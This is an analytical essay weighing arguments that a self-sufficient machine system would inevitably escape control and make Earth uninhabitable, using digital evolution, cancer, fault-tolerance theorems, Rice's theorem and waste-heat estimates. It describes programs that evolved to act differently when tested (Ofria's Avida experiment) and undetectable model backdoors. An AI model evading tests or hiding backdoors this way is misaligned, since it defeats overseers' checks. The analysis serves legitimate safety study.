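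*Computational Life* attributed the self-copiers mainly to programs interacting with and rewriting one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a detector that could identify a self-copier before it had spread, by testing whether a program could make a chain of copies through random data and still have most of its bytes in place after five steps. In the original type of experiment, the first self-copier appeared after an average of about 5 million programs, compared with about 29 million when programs were generated at random. Random generation took only about 94,000 when the researchers chose bytes that were more likely to be instructions, or to set up copying correctly.

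In another test, Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on pieces that earlier programs had copied together. If an interaction broke the limit, the simulator restored both programs to their previous state. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but no longer took over. When the researchers banned copying altogether, so that programs could only change a byte by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs still produced a self-copier within 50 million epochs.

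Together, these experiments support the proponents' claim that growth-oriented code can arise in a system nobody designed to produce it, and can spread without any program planning to. They also support the critics, because stopping such code from spreading proved much easier than stopping it from appearing, as long as something outside the population could undo what the programs did. None of the programs had to do useful work to keep running. In a self-sufficient machine system, code that took over its neighbours would usually stop them doing their jobs, which would be a strong sign of a fault, but Ellen is worried about variants that leave everything working.

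### Variants that a check misses

Ellen argues that no check can examine everything, whereas evolution tests every effect that a part has on the world. In one example, a camera has higher resolution and better zoom than a human eye, but the eye heals its own scratches, cleans itself, and assembles itself from nearby chemicals. The eye evolved in response to many circumstances that a camera designer would not consider. On this view, a machine would check for the dangers it could describe, while selection would produce variants that were dangerous in other ways.

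Ellen also maintains that error correction would favour the variants it misses, and a simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose two variants each leave 5 per cent more copies than ordinary parts, and the system removes 10 per cent of one variant's copies and 2 per cent of the other's in each round. The first variant's numbers, relative to those of ordinary parts, are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 each round, so they halve about every 12 rounds. The second variant's are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. If it starts as one part for every million ordinary ones, it will be as common as they are after about 480 rounds.

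The check does not help the second variant in absolute terms. Without it, the variant would have caught up in about 280 rounds. Checks favour a hidden variant only if the visible one would otherwise have crowded it out. For example, suppose that avoiding detection slows a variant's growth to 3 per cent a round, while its more visible rival grows by 5 per cent. Without a check, the visible variant would win. If the check removes 10 per cent of the visible variant each round and none of the hidden one, the hidden variant takes over instead. Ellen is therefore right that checks can change which variant succeeds, and that avoiding detection can be worth the slower growth. But this does not show that a system with checks is worse off than one without.

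A second test can also make up for gaps in the first. If it removes 3 per cent of the copies that the first one leaves, the second variant's numbers are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.998, and it slowly declines. This works only if whatever gets a part past one test does not also get it past the other. Tests of similar things, such as two inspections of the same code, would probably miss the same variants, while a measurement of the river and an inspection of the pumps are less likely to do so.

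An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria shows how a population can get around a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. Ofria was using Avida, a system like Tierra in which programs that solve small computing tasks earn extra processing time and can therefore copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates, without the complication of their getting faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

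Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they seemed dead during the test and copied quickly afterwards. When he made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment, speeds kept rising. Some programs now performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed could use the same tasks to copy faster later.

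Ofria had removed every fast mutant that showed its speed in the test, which left the ones that did not. No program knew about the test or planned to deceive him. The result is the best evidence for Ellen's claim in any of the digital experiments, because nobody designed or foresaw the evasion, and fixing the first gap in the test left another.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in the main environment, instead of relying on the separate test, and removing any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had. This worked because he knew what he wanted to prevent and could measure it directly where it mattered, so a program could not pass by behaving differently in the test. A machine variant's effects on the air or water, however, might take decades to show. Ofria could also pause the whole simulation, which the operator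 of a planet-wide industry could not do.

### Cancer and the size of the body

Petillo compared rogue machine parts to cancer but left open whether a machine would suppress them better or worse than a body suppresses cancer. If suppression became harder as a system grew, a machine the size of the world's industry would have serious difficulty controlling its rogue parts.

Biologists can look for such a pattern by comparing animals of different sizes. An elephant has roughly 60 times as many cells as a person. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of people died of cancer and that every cell in either species had the same chance of causing it. Fewer than two elephants in a million would avoid dying of cancer. But elephants seem to die of it less often than people do. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to a similar mismatch between mice and people, which biologists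 now call Peto's paradox.

Animals with more cells need stronger suppression of cancer, and elephants have evolved it partly through extra copies of TP53, a gene that makes cells with damaged DNA stop dividing or die. Elephants have about 20 copies in each set of chromosomes, compared with one in people, and elephant cells self-destruct more readily after DNA damage.

Zoologists disagree about how widely this holds. In *Nature* in 2022, Orsolya Vincze and colleagues analysed records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species and found that a species' risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of its body mass and life expectancy. George Butler and colleagues disputed this in *PNAS* in 2025. They compared 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found more cancer in larger species, so on their evidence there is no paradox. They also found less cancer in birds and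 mammals whose lineages had evolved large bodies quickly, which suggests that better defences evolved along with the larger bodies.

Even if Butler and his colleagues are right, the increase is far smaller than the number of cells would suggest, since no large species comes close to the near-certain death from cancer in the elephant calculation. This counts against the view that suppression must fail once a system has enough parts, and fits better with the view that the problem grows with size but remains manageable. However, no species has eliminated cancer, and the argument that substrate-needs convergence is inevitable requires only one failure that the system can't reverse.

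The project participant who replied to the information-theory argument had also compared rogue machine parts to cancer. People limit cancer through cells that mostly cooperate, an immune system, and medicine. If these fail, only one person dies, because the tumour does not normally spread to anyone else. A singleton has no such limit on the damage, so the participant thought it would have to fight cancer perfectly. Perfection might not be necessary, because a large system could isolate a damaged region and rebuild it from elsewhere, but that would be difficult if the machines constantly exchanged code. Tasmanian devils spread a tumour by biting one another's faces, and it has killed much of the wild population.

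The same reply raises the question of how suppression would improve. Elephants gained their extra copies of TP53 because elephants with weaker defences left fewer calves. A singleton would not belong to a population of singletons, so this process would not improve its defences. It would have to improve them by design, which would be faster if it understood the problem but might not happen at all if it did not.

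Finally, an elephant that destroys a tumour protects itself, whereas the variants in Landry's argument could harm people without harming the machine. The evidence from cancer shows that a large system can suppress parts that threaten its own survival, but not that it would suppress parts that threaten only people. A designer would have to add that protection, and selection could weaken it only if some machines inherited a less effective version and left more copies as a result.

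## Can error correction hold for as long as the system runs?

A self-sufficient machine system would have to build its safeguards out of parts that fail. Sensors drift, memory chips lose bits, and the machines that repair them break down too. Landry and Ellen expect these failures to eventually overwhelm the safeguards, partly because the system could check itself only with its own parts. However, mathematicians have proved that unreliable parts can correct one another's errors indefinitely under certain conditions.

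### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers had thousands of vacuum tubes, and a fault in one could ruin a long calculation. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann proposed running three copies of each component and passing on the answer that at least two of them gave. The device that counts the votes can fail as well, so he included its failures in the calculation. Suppose each of the three inputs is independently wrong with probability p, and the voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability e. The output is then wrong with probability

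p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If e is 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many stages the signal passes through. Each stage adds new errors but removes nearly all of those left by the stage before. If e is more than one in six, the errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann lowered the final error rate by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and taking the majority value. In one example, he considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes whose components failed once in every 200 operations. With about 14,000 wires in each bundle, the machine would run for eight hours between errors. Nobody could have built this at the time, but it required only a finite number of components.

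Von Neumann's result answers one of Ellen's worries about self-inspecting machines, that every error checker would need its own checker. In his design, each stage corrects the mistakes of the voters before it, so the voters need no separate inspectors.

The computer scientist Péter Gács went further and designed a machine that could compute for ever under constant noise, publishing a version in 1986 and a fuller one in 2001. The machine is a row of simple cells, each of which repeatedly updates itself based on its neighbours, with a small chance of error at every step. Each block of cells imitates a larger, more reliable cell, blocks of those imitate a still more reliable one, and so on. Noise damages the blocks too, because they are only patterns in the cells, so the cells must constantly rebuild them. Many researchers had expected any such row to lose all trace of its starting state eventually.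 Gács proved that an infinite row need not, and that a finite row can last for a time that grows much faster than its length.

If the number of backup copies is fixed, they will almost certainly all fail at the same time eventually, because a constant risk adds up over time. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Indefinite Survival Through Backup Copies* (2012) that the number of copies has to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time to give a chance of surviving for ever.

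For example, suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, and the system replaces lost copies at the end of the year. With two copies, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000 a year, and the system will almost certainly have lost both within 100,000 years. Now suppose it always keeps one more copy than the year number has digits, so it has two copies through year 9, three through year 99, and eleven in year one billion. The chance that it ever loses them all is about 0.1 per cent.

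These theorems rule out the broadest reading of the control inequality, under which no system could correct its own errors indefinitely. But they all require faults to be roughly independent. Gács allowed some dependence, provided that faults at any ten chosen places and times were about as unlikely to occur together as ten independent faults.

### Five copies and a shared fault

Suppose a system keeps five copies of its safety rules. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted on any given day, and every night the system restores the damaged copies from an intact one. It loses the rules only if all five copies are corrupted on the same day, which has a chance of one in ten billion. Over a thousand years, the total risk is about one in 27,000.

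This assumes that the system can tell which copies are intact, for instance from a checksum. If it relied on a majority vote instead, three copies that went wrong in the same way would outvote the other two. Three of the five would go wrong on the same day about once in 280 years.

If a fault could also corrupt all five copies at once, with a chance of one in a million a day, the risk over a thousand years would rise to about 30 per cent. Another five copies would not reduce that risk. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the designer would have to make the shared fault about 36 times rarer.

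One in a million is also an optimistic assumption. It means that only one in 10,000 of a copy's faults affects the other copies too. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants often assume that 1 to 10 per cent of a component's failures share a cause with failures in its backups. At 1 per cent, the system in the example would lose all five copies about once every 27 years.

Backups have failed because they shared a fault with the main system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two guidance units running identical software. Both shut down when the software tried to store a number too large for the space set aside for it, the backup a fraction of a second before the main unit. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

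Writing each copy differently helps less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs were individually reliable, but across a million tests they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Boeing nevertheless put three different makes of processor in each of the 777's three flight computers.

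The strength of a design with many safeguards therefore depends mostly on how different they are. Dakara, the commenter who proposed a machine with a 20-year term, argued for many safeguards in a discussion with Petillo, partly reproduced in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*. Dakara suggested that a superintelligent AI could build 100 layers of defence, and if evolution disabled one, the other 99 would detect this and replace it. On this argument, evolution would have to break all 100 at the same moment, and the AI could add thousands more.

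If each layer failed independently with a chance of 1 per cent a day, the chance of all 100 failing on the same day would be one in 10²⁰⁰. That figure is almost useless for judging a real machine, where the risk would come from whatever the layers had in common, such as a sensor design, a supplier or a mistaken belief about what harms people. Dakara suggested elsewhere that the monitors could differ from one another, which is the right remedy, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that one mind designing all the layers would have trouble making them fail independently.

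### The aircraft and its door

Similar reasoning lay behind the exchange about aircraft under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. The reader who denied that small errors must compound had also suggested that an AI could work well below the limit of its abilities and use the spare resources for backups, so that small errors cancelled out. Because designing such protections takes intelligence, the reader expected a superintelligent AI to find control easier than people do.

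The proponent used the Boeing door to show how small causes can combine. A worker might have left out the bolts because a text message distracted him, and an inspector might have skipped the check after a quarrel at home. Passengers escaped only because of where they had chosen to sit. In the proponent's view, control fails wherever intelligent agents forget to look, usually at a level of detail that the procedures did not cover.

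Those details about the workers were imaginary. The door was a panel called a door plug, which blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. American investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody made the required record of the plug's removal, and the inspection depended on that record, so nobody inspected the plug. Nobody died, and the two seats beside the hole were empty.

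The real story supports the proponent's case better than the invented one. A single omission disabled the checks that came after it, so the failures had a shared cause. In the invented story, two people made unrelated mistakes, a coincidence that more inspectors would have made rarer.

But the accident did not compound. Airlines grounded the aircraft, inspectors found loose bolts on others, and the next failure became less likely. Airlines fly tens of millions of flights a year with only a handful of fatal accidents, which supports the reader's claim that people can keep error rates very low in complicated systems. It does not show that they can keep them at zero. Aviation became safe by learning from accidents that killed people. A machine that ran the whole planet could learn from small failures, but not from one that killed everybody.

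Petillo doubted that engineering's track record would carry over to such a machine, partly because people suffer when they damage the natural world they depend on. Aviation partly supports this, because passengers, pilots and airlines all suffer when aircraft crash.

### When there is no correct version to restore

Error correction needs a reference to compare against, which is harder to find at the higher levels of abstraction that Landry worries about. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and an error can consist of many connections that together produce the wrong response to an unusual input, even if no single number is wrong. In an automated economy, an error might be a trade pattern that slowly ruins the soil.

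Ellen cites neural networks with hidden backdoors, which behave normally until a particular input triggers them, as evidence that inspection can miss such errors. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the model's internals would not help. This is a strong result about the limits of inspection, but it depends on someone deliberately using cryptography to hide the backdoor. Evolution can also produce behavior that a test misses, as it did in Ofria's experiment, but nothing suggests that it would produce faults as hard to detect as those hidden with cryptography.

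Learning makes the reference uncertain in a different way. A system that restores yesterday's copy loses what it learned today, but accepting today's version may preserve a mistake. Suppose each day's learning raises the amount of pollution a controller allows by 0.01 per cent. A check that compares each version with the one before and ignores changes of less than 1 per cent will never flag the drift, yet after 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the controller will allow 2.7 times as much pollution as it did at first. A check that compares each version with the original and ignores changes of less than 5 per cent would catch the drift after about 490 days.

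A system can correct gradual drift if it keeps an original to compare itself with. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* does this by consulting fresh copies of its founding mind. But some departures from the original will be improvements that the system needs, and somebody has to decide which ones.

Ellen's objection that monitoring takes more code than it covers depends on how much monitoring each piece of code needs. If each piece needed two monitors, and each monitor needed two more, the total would grow without limit. If one monitor could watch ten pieces of code or ten other monitors, all the monitors together would add only about 11 per cent to the size of the system. The regress therefore defeats error correction only if the system has to track nearly every effect of every part. Ellen thinks it does, because a tiny effect can grow into a large one.

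The machine may also be too slow to check new code before the code does damage. Ellen adds that the machine could not learn the code's full effects without running it, because those effects depend on what the code interacts with.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 showed that software can spread faster than people can respond. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and computers with the patch were immune. Slammer spread through connections that let it copy itself without permission, and a designer can close such connections. A system could also run new code on a few isolated machines, as firms already do, and release it more widely after a delay. This would stop the fastest harms but would not reveal those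 that appear only at scale.

### Gases, orbits and weather

Petillo compares a gas, where errors cancel, with three orbiting bodies, where they grow. A small error in the position of one body changes its pull on the other two, which changes their positions and therefore their pull on the first, adding to the original error.

A one-millimetre error that doubles every day grows to more than a thousand kilometres in 30 days. Better measurements help little, because halving the initial error gains only one more day of accurate prediction. Meteorologists face the same problem and cannot forecast the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. Proponents are therefore right that more intelligence would not let a machine foresee its effects on the world centuries ahead.

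A controller can keep a system on course without predicting its distant future. The James Webb Space Telescope would drift out of its orbit if left alone, because a small deviation grows about 2.5-fold every three weeks. Its operators correct its course about that often, and they do not need to know where it would be in a hundred years. Similarly, a controller that makes daily checks on an error that doubles every day can hold it to a few millimetres if each check is accurate to about a millimetre.

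Control theorists have worked out the minimum information that such steering requires. If a deviation doubles every day, the controller has to receive a little over one bit of information about it per day. Ten separate deviations of this kind require a little over ten bits per day. This is the kind of control inequality the proponents want, since it compares the control needed with the control available, and either can be larger. A system that grew tenfold, with ten times as many unstable processes and ten times as many sensors, would be no worse off.

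The theorem assumes that the controller has identified the unstable processes and can counteract them. A self-sufficient machine system would encounter processes it had not identified, and some of its effects, such as species extinctions and melted ice sheets, could not be undone.

Dakara accepted that parts of the world are chaotic but argued that chaos is bounded and comes in degrees, so an AI could still control what mattered. Petillo called this "a valid crux". He compares a self-sufficient machine to Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who has brilliant models of history but can only nudge events. Seldon succeeds because individual surprises average out, as they do in a gas, but Petillo doubts that they do so in the real world. However, Seldon set his plan in motion and died, whereas the machine could keep adjusting its nudges as events unfolded.

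### Getting there, and what else happens on the way

In *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up post, Petillo narrows the dispute to how much control is needed, because critics mostly assume that errors in an AI system will be fairly small. Petillo suggests that critics and proponents have different kinds of error in mind. Engineers usually think from wide to narrow. They survey a field, choose a goal and build something to reach it, so they see an error as a shortfall from that goal. The argument for substrate-needs convergence runs from narrow to wide. A designer who understands a small part of the world builds something with consequences far outside that part, and some of those consequences change what the designer does next.

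Jet aircraft illustrate both. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have put much less effort into preventing the harm that flying does to everybody else. The effects of jets have also fed back into engineering, for example by encouraging development for military use. Petillo's other example is the plough. It produced more food and, though its makers did not intend this, helped bring about dense populations, ruling elites and large-scale war, which in turn created demand for further inventions.

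Von Neumann and Gács proved that a machine can keep computing what its designer specified, which is wide-to-narrow control. Their theorems don't cover how the specified system affects its surroundings, so a machine could compute perfectly for a million years while the factories in its specification warmed the sea.

Petillo then asks whether an AI that cared about people would correct its side effects as it noticed them, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl whatever path it takes. Petillo answers that evolution pulls towards a different resting point and is the stronger force, because it acts on every part of the system all the time and will exploit any flaw. The machine would be learning unpredictable things in unplanned environments, through many components that all affect one another. But constant pressure can be weak, as selection is where variants leave nearly the same number of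 copies. Gravity also acts on every part of a bridge all the time, and engineers build bridges that stand because they know how strong it is.

The post also considers the objection that the same reasoning would prove that people must destroy themselves even without AI, since they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions either. Petillo repeats that people depend on the living world and adds that problems such as climate change are solvable. This concession is important because if people can solve planetary problems without being able to predict or control everything, then the lack of complete control does not by itself doom a system. The argument then depends on the claim that a machine would have no lasting reason to protect people, and a designer would try to give it one.

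### Ashby's law and the number of things to control

Ashby's law, the best-known general limit on control, is a natural place to look for support for the control inequality. In its simplest form, the law is that a controller with R kinds of response to D kinds of disturbance cannot keep the number of different outcomes below D/R. With 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 100 kinds of response, there will be at least ten different outcomes.

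This holds when each disturbance would lead to a different outcome if met with the same response, so disturbances that do not change the outcome do not count. The law also does not require a single outcome, so the controller has done enough if people can live with all ten.

Ashby's law does not show whether D or the number of possible responses will grow faster. A proponent could argue that D is practically unlimited for a machine that acts on the whole world and keeps learning, since the number of possible interactions grows rapidly as components are added. But the number of possible responses grows in the same way. Ten valves that can each be open or shut give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

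A designer can also reduce the disturbances. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which protects the animal from almost all the effects of many kinds of blows and bites. A machine could likewise use standard parts, keep its factories far from people, or stop making things whose effects it did not understand. Dakara argued to Petillo that an AI persuaded by the proponents' case could stop improving its own intelligence or deliberately make itself simpler. Petillo asked at what point it would stop being a superintelligence. Dakara was happy for that to happen, so long as people had benefited from the AI.

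Petillo's formula, y = xᵃ − xᵇ, expresses the same contest, with b as the rate at which the need for control grows. The reliability theorems give an idea of what b might be. If the only threat is independent random faults, the number of backups needed for each part grows with the logarithm of the number of parts. A machine with a million parts then needs only about twice as much protection per part as one with a thousand, so the burden of control hardly grows faster than the machine. If the system had to check every pair of parts for unwanted interactions, the burden would grow as the square of the number of parts. If it had to check every possible combination, the burden would double with each new part and soon exceed the machine's capacity.

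The value of b depends on how much a designer can rule out beforehand. Engineers build narrow connections between parts, which brings the burden closer to the first case. Petillo said both of the formula's premises looked like factual statements about how AI works, but was not sure what would count as proof of them. Measuring how the work of checking grows in large software systems or automated factories would be a start, though no factory yet runs without people.

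### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry also argues for the inequality from Rice's theorem, which he discussed on The Jim Rutt Show. To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever open a certain valve. Given a program that has nothing to do with the valve, we could write a new program that runs it and opens the valve when it finishes. Running the checker on the new program would show whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

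Replying to Dakara, a proponent claimed that no program can "even approximately" determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property in a relevant period of time. That goes well beyond what Rice proved. His theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that is right about most programs or one that sometimes declines to answer. It also doesn't concern how long a checker takes.

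Engineers have used both openings. In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, met their specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the team chose a single program and wrote it so that they could check it. Linux takes the other approach with small programs that users ask to run inside its core. It checks each one first and rejects any it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones.

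Others have drawn too much from Rice's theorem before. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, that no algorithm could decide in general whether an AI would harm people. Popular accounts presented the paper as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences, so the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The response traces the core of the argument to Rice and denies that the argument implies this. If it did, the established field of formal verification, in which engineers prove that particular systems meet their specifications, would also be a waste of money.

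The proponent also argued that a learning machine counts as an arbitrary program because nobody can predict what it will learn. This would be decisive if the machine had to install whatever it learned. But the machine could refuse any change that its checker could not prove safe, as Linux does with a visiting program. It would lose some useful changes and might adapt more slowly, and Ellen would question whether it could then survive in a changing world.

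It is harder to say what the checker should prove. The seL4 proof covered what the code did inside the computer and assumed that the hardware worked as specified. Nobody has a specification of "people stay alive" that a proof could use, because it would have to describe the atmosphere, the oceans and the human body. Engineers also have no general way to verify large neural networks, even for simpler properties.

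### Controlling what matters

Dakara thought that some of the disagreement came from an impossibly strict idea of control. A man can control where a chair stands in his own room, even though a burglar might be moving it while he is out. If control meant excluding every such possibility, nobody would control anything, including their own arms. Petillo did not think definitions were the problem. Petillo was willing to grant that the man controls the chair, but doubted whether the same kind of control could extend to a machine's effects on the whole world.

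The proponents have good reason for that doubt, because any model used for control leaves out most of the world. The proponent who discussed Boeing argued that deciding what to leave out is a different problem from modelling the rest accurately. In that view, every engineering disaster reveals a factor that somebody had wrongly treated as irrelevant, and more layers of control do not help if they all leave out the same factor, as with the shared fault of the five copies.

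A system could partly avoid this problem by monitoring people's health and surroundings directly, as Ofria did when he measured what his programs actually did. It would then need time to find the cause of any harm and reverse it.

Suppose a pollutant doubles every year and people begin to fall ill at 1 per cent of the lethal level. The machine would have about six and a half years before the pollutant killed them. That would be plenty of time for a machine that could close the responsible factories in a year, but not for one that needed 20 years to replace them. If the pollutant went on rising for decades after the factories closed, even the faster machine could be too late.

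## Do machines need conditions that people cannot survive?

A machine system could fail to control most of its effects without killing anyone, as long as people could survive the conditions it created. The conclusion that everyone dies therefore depends on step 7 of Petillo's argument, the claim that the physical needs of silicon machines and living things are incompatible. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives this step only four sentences, and Petillo calls it "non-controversial".

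This step in the argument combines three claims: making hardware requires conditions lethal to people, running hardware requires them too, and growth would spread them over the whole planet. Making hardware does require such conditions, but running it mostly does not, so the argument depends on whether growth would spread them that widely.

### Inside a chip factory

Chips start as quartz, which furnaces turn into raw silicon at about 2,000 °C. Manufacturers purify the silicon, melt it again at 1,414 °C to grow a single crystal, and slice the crystal into wafers. Later they heat the wafers to around 1,000 °C to grow thin insulating layers. Machines print the finest circuits with ultraviolet light from plasma at about 220,000 °C, which they make by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Chipmaking also uses dangerous gases. Arsine, a source of the arsenic that changes how silicon conducts, endangers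 life at three parts per million, and silane catches fire on contact with air.

Technicians nevertheless work a few metres away, because the tin plasma is a speck inside a vacuum chamber and the gases travel through sealed pipes. The clean room around the machines stays at about 21 °C. A typical clean room allows about 3,500 particles of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic metre, while ordinary city air can have 35 million. The technicians wear suits mainly to avoid contaminating the chips.

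Unlike the barrier in Landry's argument, the walls of a chip factory are worth maintaining for machines, because dust ruins chips. But the walls protect only what is inside. Factories keep the air pressure in a clean room slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out and dust stays out. Separate equipment cleans the exhaust before it reaches the neighbours. Chip production doesn't depend on most of this equipment, so a system that cared nothing for people could save energy by switching most of it off.

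A large chip factory can also use around 38 million litres of purified water a day, about as much as 33,000 American households. Machines would therefore compete with people for fresh water, but they would need the planet to keep some.

### Running the hardware

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* adds that silicon machines would need heat during manufacture and cold during operation. Chips do waste less current at low temperatures, but data centres generally supply their servers with air at 18 to 27 °C, and pacemakers have worked inside people, at 37 °C, for more than 60 years. Any conflict between a pacemaker and the body's needs arises in the factory, which can be on another continent, so merging people with machines need not bring that conflict into the body.

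Physics also limits how much a machine on Earth could gain from extreme cold. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, so at 3 K (three degrees above absolute zero) it is a hundredth of what it is at 300 K, about room temperature. But a refrigerator would have to pump the heat out into surroundings at 300 K, and even a perfect one would use up the entire saving, so the machine would gain only if its surroundings were already cold.

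Oxygen is a better example of a difference, because people need it and it corrodes metal. In 2018 Microsoft lowered 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney in a sealed steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen. When engineers raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen had helped, along with the absence of people bumping into things. Machines might well do better without oxygen, but Microsoft could provide those conditions inside the cylinder without changing the air outside it.

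### A wider range includes the human one

Ellen writes in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that standardised hardware would be "robust over, and need, a much wider range of temperatures and pressures" than human bodies can handle. A similar sentence appears in *The Control Problem*, and one reader identified it as probably the core claim to dispute.

Tolerating conditions that people cannot survive is different from needing them. Electronics that work from −40 to 85 °C, as many industrial chips do, also work at 20 °C, so their robustness is no reason to change the climate. By definition, a self-sufficient machine system would also have to start on Earth as it is now, with its first mines, power stations and factories already making and running everything in current conditions. It could not need a different environment, though it might work better in one.

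Ellen relies on this second possibility in describing a "terraforming gap", a large difference between the Earth's present conditions and those that machines would modify it towards. Selection would only weakly favour machines that deliberately close such a gap. If one variant spent energy removing oxygen from the air, every other machine would rust less too, including rivals that had spent no energy on it. A variant that put a better coating on its own parts would keep the benefit to itself, so selection would favour the coating.

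Removing the oxygen from the air would also be an enormous job. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 quadrillion tonnes of it, and burning all the fossil fuel geologists think exists would use up only a few per cent. If machines covered the planet and photosynthesis stopped, people would starve long before they suffocated, because the decay of all plants and soil organic matter would use up less than 1 per cent of the oxygen.

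By-products are different because a variant loses nothing by releasing them. For example, chipmakers etch wafers with tetrafluoromethane. Any that escapes stays in the air for about 50,000 years, and each tonne causes roughly 7,000 times as much warming over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas does no direct harm to machines or to people's lungs. Chips also use some 60 chemical elements, far more than the human body needs, and mining them can bring up arsenic, lead and cadmium.

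These examples fit Ellen's more careful point that a machine could measure and control temperature and pressure but not the innumerable subtler conditions its parts would come to depend on. Ellen does not name any of these subtler conditions. For the argument to work, at least one would have to be lethal to people almost everywhere and go unnoticed until it was too late. Scientists found tetrafluoromethane in the air with ordinary instruments, though they had to look for it.

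The case for incompatibility therefore depends much less on what machines need than on whether they grow without regard to what they release. Their wide tolerance still matters, because they could keep working in conditions that had already killed everyone.

### How much heat a growing industry gives off

Heat is a by-product that no industry can avoid. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it first lights a room or moves a train. Two researchers who study the conditions for life on planets, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how far this heat would warm an Earth-like planet if energy use kept growing. Their formula is

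ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the planet's starting temperature (288 K, or 15 °C) and Q is the waste heat given off per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives.

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of roughly 20 terawatts (TW). Spread over the planet, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. According to the formula, warming the Earth by 10 K would take about 35 watts per square metre, or 17,800 TW, nearly 900 times as much as people use today.

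The table applies the formula to the danger levels that Balbi and Lingam collected, starting from 20 TW. Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year in the industrial era. The 30 per cent column stands for a much faster, fully automated economy.

| Warming | What Balbi and Lingam associate with it | Power needed | Time at 2% growth | Time at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible global collapse of biodiversity | 10,400 TW | 316 years | 24 years |
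| 10 K | Heat stress in many species | 17,800 TW | 343 years | 26 years |
| 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and other placental mammals | 21,500 TW | 353 years | 27 years |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water | 87,900 TW | 424 years | 32 years |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed simulations of industrial regions, the formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. With a standard estimate of the feedbacks, 10 K of warming might take only about a third of the power in the table. That would shorten the time only a little, to about 290 years at 2 per cent growth or 22 years at 30 per cent, because the last tripling of power takes a small part of the total time. The oceans, however, would delay the warming somewhat.

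The growth rate also determines how much warning there would be. At 2 per cent a year, power use takes 108 years to rise from the level that causes 6 K of warming to the level that causes 42 K. At 30 per cent, it takes about eight years.

Waste heat is good evidence for the proponents in one respect. Growth that nobody stopped would be enough to make the planet uninhabitable, even without a hostile machine or a new kind of variant. But the harm is easy to foresee and measure, so it is a poor example of an effect that no control loop could detect.

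### Sunlight and farmland

The figures in the table are for energy from fuels such as uranium or coal, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels add less heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. In the most favourable case that Balbi and Lingam consider, this added heat is 30 per cent of the power collected.

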